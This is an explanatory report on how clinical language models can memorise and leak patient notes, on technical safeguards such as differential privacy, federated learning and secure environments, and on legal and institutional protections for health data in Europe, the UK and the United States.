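### What a model retains from its training notes

A language model can memorise some passages of its training text word for word, so a model trained on clinical notes may later reproduce part of a patient's file. Repeated passages are the most likely to be memorised, and clinicians often copy text from one note into the next. Small edits to the copied text don't prevent memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual tools for removing duplicates leave near-duplicates in place.

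To measure leakage, testers plant made-up facts, called canaries, in the training data and check whether the model has learned them. They also compare the model's predictions for patients whose records were in the training data with those for similar patients whose records were not, because a good medical model will often predict correctly for patients it has never seen. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), a model predicted HIV from a record showing a very low count of one type of immune cell, much as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls. The researchers flagged the second prediction for further checks because the model might have been recalling a particular patient.

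Models trained on raw clinical notes can leak a lot of patient information. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system and found 3,192 identifiers in the text the models regenerated. Of 200 outputs they read by hand, 98 contained potentially sensitive details such as diagnoses or family relationships.

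The risk that a medical language model will leak patient details depends on how much an outsider must already know to extract them. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 notes with the names left in, then tested it with different amounts of background information. Given only public facts such as age, job and marital status, the model revealed sensitive diagnoses about as well as guessing would, with an average AUROC of 0.53. Given the details on an appointment reminder, which a billing clerk or a relative might have, the average rose to 0.74, with 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

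In this last test, 98% of the model's statements that a person had had an abortion were correct. But about half the people in the test had an abortion on record, compared with 7.7% of the patients in the training data. At the same error rates, about 80% of such statements would be correct for the whole training group, which is still accurate enough to do harm.

This was close to a worst case. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had not received the further training that chat products get. Also, 36% of the copied words were stock phrases that reveal nothing, such as lists of normal findings. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a much smaller model trained on coded events instead of text. They gave each of 228,508 patients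 a random label, A or B, and the trained model recovered the labels only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.549). A model they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients recovered the labels almost perfectly, so the test does detect strong memorisation.

A model that has memorised identifiable notes contains parts of the records, so anyone who obtains it could use it to look up former patients. No police force, advertiser or insurer is known to have done so.

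### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

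In differential privacy, δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often one in 100,000, and a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Apart from that allowance, no result is more than about 7.4 times as likely with a woman's data as without them at ε = 2. At ε = 6, the factor is about 403. Someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her note was in the training data could, after studying the model, become at most 88% sure of it at ε = 2, but 99.8% sure at ε = 6.

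Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each training example can change the model's weights and adding random noise at every training step. The noise also hides real patterns, especially rare ones. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, measured this effect on 44,778 discharge summaries from intensive care, using models that assigned the 50 most common diagnosis codes to each summary. The table gives the best of several private training methods at each value of the privacy parameter ε. The last column shows how well a test could tell whether a summary had been in the training data.

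| Privacy setting | F1 score for diagnosis codes | AUROC of the membership test |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| ε = 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| ε = 4 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| ε = 2 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Even the weakest privacy setting lowered the model's score by more than a third. The models were small and read only the beginning of long summaries, so larger ones might lose less. Without any protection, the test was only slightly better than guessing, so the leak that the noise removed was modest. However, a few patients can be badly exposed even when the average leak is small, and only the formal guarantee covers them.

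The differential privacy guarantee applies to whatever the developer counts as one example. In this study that was one discharge summary, so a patient with three hospital stays in the data would have a weaker guarantee of ε = 6 instead of the stated ε = 2.

In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared differential privacy with simpler methods. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added others in which they planted the names of invented drugs. Removing names and addresses before training did little to stop a model from learning which patient took which invented drug, because a drug's name is not an identifier. Differential privacy at ε = 8 protected the planted facts well but made the model worse at predicting unseen records. The best compromise was to have a language model rewrite each record and replace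 rare details with plausible fictional ones. That method does not guarantee privacy, and real notes are messier than these records.

### Keeping notes inside the hospital

In a secure research environment, approved researchers analyse data on computers that the hospital or a public body controls, and take away only results such as summary tables. The European Health Data Space will require such environments for much of its research access. van Drumpt, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space*, separate input privacy, which protects the data during the analysis, from output privacy, which concerns what the results reveal. They found that the use of privacy technologies in such data spaces was still largely theoretical.

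A trained model can carry patient data out of a secure environment. Ronaghi and colleagues worked entirely inside one, and no clinical text left it, but publishing their model would have released parts of many patients' notes. Staff therefore have to test a model for memorised text before it leaves, just as they check tables for groups small enough to identify someone.

This arrangement also costs hospitals money, and Šuster and colleagues doubted that institutions with small research departments could supply the computing power. They added that visiting one hospital at a time does not help with rare diseases.

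Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their notes. A coordinator sends the current model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own notes and returns only the changes to the weights, which the coordinator averages before starting the next round. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model trained this way on notes from two sources scored 0.850 on finding medical terms in one of them, compared with 0.856 for a model trained on the pooled notes. On recognising how terms relate to each other, such as which dose belongs to which drug, it scored 0.860, while models trained at a single site averaged 0.648.

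The weight changes that hospitals share can reveal text. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a dishonest coordinator tampered with the shared model and saw each hospital's unprotected changes. The coordinator recovered between 27% and 75% of short passages exactly, and fewer when each update drew on more text. Hospitals can prevent most of this leakage by checking the model they receive, encrypting their updates so that the coordinator sees only the total, and adding noise. However, most federated systems in health care lack formal privacy guarantees, according to a review cited in *Fed-XLM-R*.

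Synthetic notes, which a model writes in the style of real ones, are meant to be shared freely, but they can still contain real details. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) tested for this by planting five sets of invented personal details in the training data, each repeated 100 times. Without differential privacy, three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes. The review *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025) warns that the more closely synthetic notes resemble real ones, the more they may reveal about individuals, and that automatic privacy scores cannot rule this out.

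Safer notes tend to be less useful. Dufour and Duncan also trained a model on synthetic summaries from a differentially private generator, and the model scored only about 0.22 on diagnosis codes, however much they relaxed ε. *LusoClin* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic notes in European Portuguese, reports nonsense and medical errors in some of them and concludes that such notes can supplement real data but not replace them. Synthetic notes seem best suited to teaching, testing software and early development, after which researchers can move to real notes in a secure environment.

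### Storing less

Police cannot obtain data that nobody has kept. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed the company behind the messaging app Signal for information about two phone numbers. The company could hand over only the creation date of one account and the date of its last connection. No health service has published a comparable case, but the same principle applies to a period-tracking app or a chatbot.

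European law already requires organisations to collect only the data they need and to keep them no longer than necessary, a rule called data minimisation. A clinic applying it might record that a patient took oxycodone without a prescription but leave out that the pills came from a friend, because that detail has little bearing on her care and could incriminate the friend. It should still record the drug, because her doctors need to know about it.

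Early deletion works better for recordings, chat logs and website data than for medical notes, which clinics in most US states must keep for years. Deletion also has to be routine, because someone who deletes files after a subpoena arrives may be committing a crime. Copies can remain after the original is deleted, a problem ICE found with the Medicaid file.

Running a model on the patient's device avoids creating a copy of their data on a company's servers. This is now practical for many tasks. The small models in Dufour and Duncan's study need 4.4 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, and *Fed-XLM-R* describes a program that sorts mental health messages by urgency on much weaker devices. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move users' location histories, which can show visits to clinics, from its servers to their phones. Police had been using the data on those servers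 to get lists of people who had been near a place.

Processing health data on the phone protects users only if the result stays there too. Flo's app showed users where they were in their cycles, but it also sent that result to Meta. A cloud backup can put the data on a company's server as well. Police can still search the phone, but in the United States they generally need a warrant to do so, whereas a subpoena may be enough to get data from a company.

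The documented advertising cases require the simplest form of this safeguard, removing the tracking code. De-identifying a hospital's notes would not have prevented any of them, because the data came from web pages and apps.

### Which uses each measure can stop

| Measure | Police | Advertisers | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | No effect on a demand for the original file; makes research copies hard to search by name | Keeps diagnoses out of personal profiles unless someone re-identifies the patients | Prevents looking up an applicant, but not training a pricing model |
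| Differential privacy | Prevents extracting a patient's details from a model; no effect on files | Same protection for patients; the model can still pick out likely buyers | Same protection for patients; the model can still score applicants |
| Secure research environment | Files stay within reach of a warrant | Prevents copying or buying the notes | Prevents copying the notes, but not reusing a model that leaves |
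| Federated learning | Creates no central pool to demand; each hospital's files remain | Creates no central pool to buy | Creates no central pool, but the finished model can be reused |
| Synthetic notes | Worthless as evidence unless real details leak in | Contain no real person to target | Can still train a pricing model, usually a worse one |
| Collecting less and deleting early | Leaves less to hand over | Leaves less to share, especially without tracking code | Leaves less to find, though applicants must still answer questions |
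| Processing on the device | Leaves the company nothing to hand over; police can search the phone | Works if the app sends nothing out | Works unless the insurer makes sharing a condition of cover |

None of these measures stops an insurer from scoring a new applicant with a model it has lawfully obtained. In the imagined case of the psychiatric patients' voice recordings, the hospital could protect the volunteers well by adding differential privacy, a secure environment and prompt deletion to the anonymisation. The insurer could still use the model to get a depression score from the phone call of someone who was not a volunteer, though the score would perhaps be slightly less accurate.

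Differential privacy guarantees that a model trained with any one woman's data is almost the same as one trained without it. The model therefore gives her nearly the same score even if she refuses to volunteer her data.

The audit by Stibbe and colleagues shows the same thing in measurements. They gave their model the opening part of patients' coded histories and let it continue them. It produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for depressed patients from the training data and in 16.8% for depressed patients it had never processed. For a privacy auditor this is good news, because the model did not single out its own patients. For an insurer it would mean that the model works as well on strangers. (This one worked badly on both, since it also produced the diagnosis in 12.0% of continuations for new patients who did not have it.)

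To protect people who are not its patients, a hospital has to control who runs its model. This is a reason to answer queries from other clinics instead of publishing the model's weights.

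## Legal and institutional safeguards

A hospital that keeps its model's weights private must still decide whose queries to answer and on what terms. Lawmakers and institutions control the reuse of health data in four main ways, and most systems combine several.

| Approach | Who enforces it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The holder of the data, with a regulator or court behind it | People seldom know what they are agreeing to, and cannot consent for the strangers a model will later score |
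| A list of forbidden purposes | A regulator or court | It binds only the people and data that the law covers, and somebody has to notice the forbidden use |
| Approval by a committee | The committee, by refusing or withdrawing access | It judges a plan and may never learn what the applicant did afterwards |
| Liability after the fact | Regulators, prosecutors and people who can sue | It comes after the disclosure, and somebody must detect and prove the misuse |

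### Consent and liability

Consent comes in several forms. Under specific consent, the woman in the invented clinic note would agree to a single study. Under broad consent, she would agree to future health research in general, and others would decide which projects qualify. Dynamic consent would let her change her choices on a website as new projects appear. In an opt-out system, researchers could use her records unless she objected.

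Specific consent gives patients the most control, but it excludes everyone who does not answer the request, which can bias the results. Broad consent and opt-outs avoid most of that problem by asking people for less. However, the single yes or no they offer cannot express what people want, because support depends on who gets the data. In a 2021 Belgian survey described in *Expanding citizen engagement in the secondary use of health data* (Saelaert, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), almost three in four people would share their data for scientific research, slightly more than half would share them with drug companies, and almost half with government bodies making health policy.

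Liability applies even to misuse that nobody foresaw, and it does not restrict honest researchers. It works best against an identifiable insider. In March 2024 the London Clinic, a private hospital, reported a breach of medical information. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), closed its criminal investigation 27 months later with a formal caution (an official warning given without a trial) for a former healthcare professional who had offered to disclose the information for money.

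Regulators can require companies to destroy models built on improperly collected data. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms it had derived from the data. But applicants who don't know that an insurer has scored them have no reason to complain. Enforcement can also take years. Flo's transfers to Meta began in 2016, and the jury reached its verdict in 2025.

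### The European Health Data Space

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set up the European Health Data Space (EHDS), which combines all four approaches. Its rules on secondary use cover hospital records, insurance claims, genetic data, disease registries and data from wellness apps. According to the preamble, health data also includes inferred and derived data.

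Suppose a university team wants discharge letters from several hospitals to study antidepressants in pregnancy. It applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must designate. In its application, the team states the purpose, the data it needs and everyone who will see them, and explains why anonymous data would not be enough. The body checks that the purpose is on a permitted list, which includes health research, public health, official statistics and the training of medical algorithms. If it approves the application, it issues a data permit.

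The hospitals must then supply the letters, and can face daily fines if they obstruct the request. The team works in a secure research environment that records each user's actions. Codes replace the patients' names, and the team does not get the key that links codes to people. The deadlines allow three months for the decision, three for the hospitals and two for preparing the data, so the team could wait eight months, or 14 if the first two steps are both extended. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. The access body must delete the data within six months after the permit expires.

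The regulation also forbids certain uses of data obtained this way:

- decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their health data;
- worse terms for insurance, credit or other services, and discriminatory decisions about job offers;
- advertising and marketing;
- products likely to harm people, such as tobacco or designs meant to be addictive.

An access body can revoke the permit of a user who breaks these rules and exclude the user for up to five years. Fines for a forbidden use, or for trying to re-identify someone, can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Access bodies must also publish applications, permits and refusals, so journalists and patients' groups can see who asked for data and why.

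These protections do not apply yet. The regulation applies in general from 26 March 2027, but its rules on secondary use start on 26 March 2029. Those rules will cover genetic data, clinical trial data, and data on behaviour and social circumstances from March 2031.

Anyone can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later opt back in. Opting out does not affect permits already issued, so someone who objects the day after a permit is issued could remain in that project for ten years. Member states may also let public health authorities, and others working for them, use the data of people who have opted out if they cannot get equivalent data in time by other means.

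van Drumpt and colleagues interviewed 16 experts on the EHDS, who worried that the opt-out was too coarse and that responsibility for enforcement was unclear. Some also expected patients to tell their doctors less, or to avoid care, if confidentiality seemed uncertain. The interviews record expectations about a system that does not exist yet, but the studies of immigrants and pregnant women make the concern plausible.

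The regulation does not apply when authorities process personal data to investigate or prosecute crimes. Police could not get a permit under it, because policing is not a permitted purpose, but it does not stop them from taking a warrant to a hospital. National law still determines whether they can obtain data that way.

The EHDS bans have two other gaps. The regulation does not cover access that organisations arrange by private contract, so an insurer that buys data directly from a company must comply with the GDPR but not with the EHDS's list of prohibited uses. It is also unclear how the bans apply to trained models. If a firm trained a depression model under a permit and took it out of the secure environment as non-personal data, an insurer that never held a permit could later buy the model and run it on applicants' own data. A court might still find that the firm had broken its permit,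 especially if it had planned the sale from the start. TEHDAS2, a European project preparing for the EHDS, has written guidance to help access bodies screen applications for prohibited uses, but the guidance is not binding.

### Committees: UK Biobank and Foresight

UK Biobank holds de-identified medical and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, who gave broad consent to health research. It decides which researchers may use the data and charges them £3,000 to £9,000. In November 2023, The Observer's *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* reported that UK Biobank had given access to companies in the insurance business. Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* dates this access to between 2020 and 2023.

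The newspaper objected that Biobank had promised the opposite. In its early years, Biobank's website had told the public that insurers would not get even anonymised data. The statement disappeared in 2006, a year before the main recruitment of volunteers began. Biobank replied that it admits genuine researchers from any organisation, including insurers, if their project concerns health and serves the public interest, and that it had explained this at recruitment. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, called the claim "factually wrong and damaging", as quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies*.

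Both accounts can be largely true, because the promise came before the consent forms. Volunteers who remembered the promise had little reason to notice that the forms did not repeat it. The reuse of the records is documented, but no volunteer is known to have paid a higher premium because of it. Because names were removed from the data, any harm would more likely fall on other people, whom a model trained on the data might score.

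In 2026, UK Biobank suspended access after a dataset appeared online. In *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, the Health Research Authority attributed this to people who had accessed the data but had not followed the agreed rules, and said it was investigating whether a serious breach had occurred. Unlike the insurers, who had permission to use data that some volunteers would have refused them, these people broke sound rules. A committee that reviews applications can do little to stop approved users from breaking the rules, so it also needs a secure environment for the data.

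NHS England's Foresight project already had an institutional safeguard, since researchers at University College London and King's College London trained its national model inside NHS England's secure environment, on de-identified records of about 57 million people. Foresight predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. A model trained on nearly everyone in England should do better on rare diseases and small minority groups than one trained at a single hospital.

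The approval covered research on COVID-19, and the records from family doctors came from a collection the government had ordered for pandemic planning and research. After the project became public in May 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had consulted it about training an AI model on these records. It asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office. NHS England paused the project in June.

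The dispute was about whether the model counted as COVID-19 research. The researchers could argue that it did, since they used it to predict the effects of COVID-19, among other things. The doctors could answer that a model able to forecast almost any illness goes well beyond what they had accepted in an emergency. Nobody reported that records had left the secure environment or that a patient had come to harm. The pause shows that doctors who supply data can stop a project if they learn of it, but they learned of this one after the model had been trained. An approval process could avoid this by treating the training of a general model as a new purpose that requires a new application.

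### When the state demands the data

A data-use agreement binds only the parties who sign it, so a university's promise to a hospital to keep notes secret does not excuse it from complying with a prosecutor's subpoena. Most agreements explicitly allow disclosures "required by law". Requiring patient consent does not prevent disclosure either, because a search warrant does not depend on the patient's permission. HIPAA has exceptions for police, and a court has struck down most of its extra protection for reproductive care. To resist a demand, the holder of the records needs a law that specifically protects them. The United States has three main kinds of such laws.

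The federal regulations in 42 CFR Part 2 protect the records of federally assisted programmes that treat addiction. Nobody may use these records against a patient in a criminal, civil or administrative case without the patient's consent or a court order, and a subpoena alone is not enough. To get an order to use the records to prosecute a patient, police must convince a judge that the crime is extremely serious, that they have no other effective way to get the information, and that the public interest outweighs the harm to the patient and the programme.

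The regulations' examples of extremely serious crimes include homicide, armed robbery, and child abuse and neglect. Prosecutors have charged mothers who tested positive when they gave birth with neglect, so the protection is weaker for them than it first appears. Staff may also report suspected child abuse under state law, although the treatment records behind the report stay protected. Other exceptions cover medical emergencies, research, audits, and crimes on the premises or against staff. Since February 2026, programmes have had to comply with an updated version of the regulations, which includes civil penalties like HIPAA's.

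The regulations do not protect every mention of drug use. They do not cover the line about a friend's oxycodone in the invented note, because an ordinary clinic wrote the note.

**Certificates of confidentiality** protect identifiable, sensitive information that researchers collect about participants. Since 2017, research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has received them automatically, and other researchers can apply. The holder must not disclose the information in any federal, state or local proceeding unless the participant consents, and courts may not admit it as evidence. Outside such proceedings, researchers may disclose it with consent, for other properly reviewed research, or where a law requires it, such as a law on reporting child abuse or infectious disease.

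New York courts tested this kind of protection early, when police investigating a murder wanted photographs of patients at a methadone programme. The programme's director, Robert Newman, refused to hand them over, and in 1973 the state's highest court upheld his refusal. Courts have decided few cases since, so the stronger modern protection is largely untested.

A certificate protects a clinical NLP team's research copy of a note and the labels derived from it, but not the original, which the police can still demand from the hospital.

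About 18 states have shield laws, which restrict cooperation with other states' investigations of abortion care that is lawful where it took place. Many also cover gender-affirming care. These laws typically bar local courts and officials from enforcing the other state's subpoenas and bar clinics from handing over the records. New York applied its law in 2025, when a county clerk refused to file a Texas judgment of more than $100,000 against Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor who had prescribed abortion pills to a Texas patient, and the governor refused to extradite her to Louisiana. These cases protected a doctor, so they do not show how well the laws protect patients' records.

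Shield laws do not cover care that was illegal in the shielding state, and they generally let patients obtain their own records or consent to their release. They cannot block a valid federal demand, because federal law overrides state law. Judges who stopped the Justice Department's subpoenas for gender-care records mostly relied on the prosecutors' purposes and the limits of federal power. A state's shield law also does not protect copies held in another state. If a Texas hospital has received a woman's file through an electronic exchange, Texas police can request it from that hospital. California and Maryland have passed laws to keep certain reproductive-care data out of such exchanges.

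### Federal collection of health records

The US government has recently sought records on a much larger scale, mostly by asking insurers and health systems for entire collections. The Medicaid data it gave to immigration officers came from files it already held, but two other plans would bring in records it doesn't yet have.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, wants detailed claims data from the health plans of federal workers, retirees and their families. According to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Personnel Agency Says It Will Remove Some Identifying Info*, 65 insurers would have to send names, diagnoses, prescriptions and payments for more than 8 million people. These are billing records, so the proposal does not require clinical NLP, and nobody has reported harm from it.

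OPM argues that the plans cost about $80 billion a year, most of it public money, and that a payer should be able to look for fraud and overpayment. HIPAA lets insurers disclose records to a "health oversight agency", which OPM says it is. In June 2026 it responded to some of the criticism by announcing that its inspector general would receive the identifiable data first and pass on a copy without names, addresses or Social Security numbers. Technical staff would then replace each member's ID with a new number before analysts saw the data. OPM has defended the plan against months of concern (My Federal Retirement, *OPM Defends Plan to Access FEHB Medical Records*, 2026).

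Critics dispute both the legal basis and the safeguards:

- The insurers' association says that the law lets OPM request "reasonable reports" and examine insurers' records, but not take possession of every member's claims. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Personnel Management’s Request to Collect Claims Data* (2026) sets out this dispute without settling it.
- CVS Health told OPM that insurers would break the law by supplying data for such vague purposes, KFF Health News reported before the June revision.
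- OPM keeps the right to re-identify records. A rare illness may identify someone anyway, and OPM already holds information on the same people that would help.
- Senate Democrats object to 30 years of storage because of the risk of a breach, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Lawmakers again raise alarm over OPM’s health records collection plan*. In 2015 OPM disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people.

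Workers also have reason for concern because OPM, which sets personnel policy, would hold their medical claims during a period of mass dismissals. HIPAA does not bind OPM once it has the data, but the Privacy Act, which governs federal agencies' files on individuals, does. That Act allows disclosures that an agency announces in advance as "routine uses". According to My Federal Retirement, the June notice added disclosures to other federal agencies that run health benefits. An older OPM notice for a related claims database listed law enforcement among its routine uses.

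The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran an earlier database to which insurers contributed voluntarily. In 2019, the two sides were near a less intrusive agreement on de-identified claims, according to the Congressional Research Service. Investigators checking how clinics bill would rarely need patients' names at the start, as with the gender-care subpoenas. When KFF Health News asked OPM's general counsel, Kurt Dykstra, for examples of fraud by workers or their relatives, he said only that health care fraud does occur. Under the European Health Data Space (EHDS), by contrast, only the access body or a trusted third party could hold the key linking codes to patients.

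The second plan involves full medical records, including doctors' notes. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants data from health information exchanges, the state-level networks hospitals use to share patients' files. KFF Health News' *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records* describes a proposal by several exchanges to give HHS data from 90% of the population's records by 2028. The NIH is separately building a research platform from Medicare and Medicaid claims, medical records and wearable devices, according to WBHM's *RFK Jr. says autism database will use Medicare and Medicaid info*.

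Kennedy says that the records are needed to study autism, vaccine safety and chronic disease, and that existing systems are broken. Linked records do help such research, but decades of studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. Daniel Jernigan, a former senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said that he had pointed Kennedy to large de-identified databases that could answer such questions, and that Kennedy did not seem interested. HHS did not tell KFF Health News who has access to the data or how it protects patients. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor who uses health data in her research, accepts that governments need to collect some of it but argues that the safeguards have not kept pace (Techdirt, *RFK Jr. Wants Your Medical Records*, 2026).

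The exchanges responded differently. In Nebraska, the exchange CyncHealth won contracts worth $13.6 million, most of which it passed on to other states and vendors. It calls the work a proof of concept for public health that is not specific to autism. Indiana had shared nothing when the article appeared in June 2026. Maryland declined. Craig Behm, who runs its exchange, said its agreements with hospitals did not allow the use, which would also have needed approval from state leaders and research boards.

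### What a clinical NLP team can do

A data-use agreement gave Maryland's exchange grounds to refuse HHS's request, though it could not have blocked a subpoena. An agreement for clinical notes should name the permitted purpose, forbid re-identification and onward sharing, and require the recipient to tell the hospital about any legal demand before complying, where the law allows, so that the hospital has time to go to court.

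Enforcement of these agreements is often weak. In 2022 the BMJ reported that NHS Digital, which then managed England's health data, had found hundreds of breaches of its data-sharing agreements through audits, and that these had gone unpunished. An agreement is more credible if the hospital can cut off access the same day, which is possible in a secure environment but not after the hospital has sent a file.

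**Model licences** control what a recipient may do with a trained model. The licence for BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, forbids using it to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Commercial services set terms of use instead. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five providers and found that only Anthropic's and OpenAI's had a category of bans on surveillance and law enforcement uses. Those two companies also require human review for high-stakes uses, including insurance.

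A provider that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its terms by closing accounts, though it may not do so. Davidson and colleagues describe how users of xAI's Grok kept generating sexualised images of women and children even though the company had said it would suspend people for this. Licences on published model weights are harder to enforce, and litigation over them is rare, so they mainly deter companies that care about their reputation or expect an audit.

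Access logs can expose insiders who misuse patient records, if someone reviews them. In 2023, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State paid $240,000 to settle an HHS investigation after 23 security guards had looked at 419 people's records without a work-related reason. HIPAA requires hospitals to have systems that record such activity, and the EHDS will require access logs to be kept for at least a year. For a model, the log should record who sent each query and for what purpose, but not the full text of the note, because police could then demand the log as another source of medical information.

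Retention limits need a deletion date and a person who confirms the deletion. The team should list every copy of the data, including backups, labelled samples and files that annotators took home, as well as any model that has memorised notes. The Kurbo settlement shows that a regulator can order a company to destroy a model, but only after it has proof or a settlement. A team that kept no record of which data went into which model could not comply with such an order.

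A **written misuse assessment** covers who else might want to use the model and whether it would work for their purposes. The assessment for the clinic's depression program could be short.

| Possible user | Does it have the input? | Likely misuse | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Only with a patient's file in hand | Treating a score as evidence of neglect or danger | Deletes scores after the midwife's call, if record-keeping rules allow |
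| Advertisers | Rarely, since the program reads clinical facts | Targeting women likely to be depressed | Puts no tracking code on pages or apps that show the score |
| Life insurers | Yes, because applicants release their records | Refusing cover or raising the price | Keeps the weights private and answers queries only from clinics |

The insurer is the most serious concern because it already has the right kind of data. The team should calculate the positive predictive value in each new group and record who can stop a release. It should repeat this assessment when the model has a new owner or uses a new input, such as voice.

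The GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks before they process health data on a large scale. Organisations that do this too late may face little penalty, as a case from before the GDPR applied shows. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office found that the trust had broken data protection law. It told the trust to complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit, but did not fine it.
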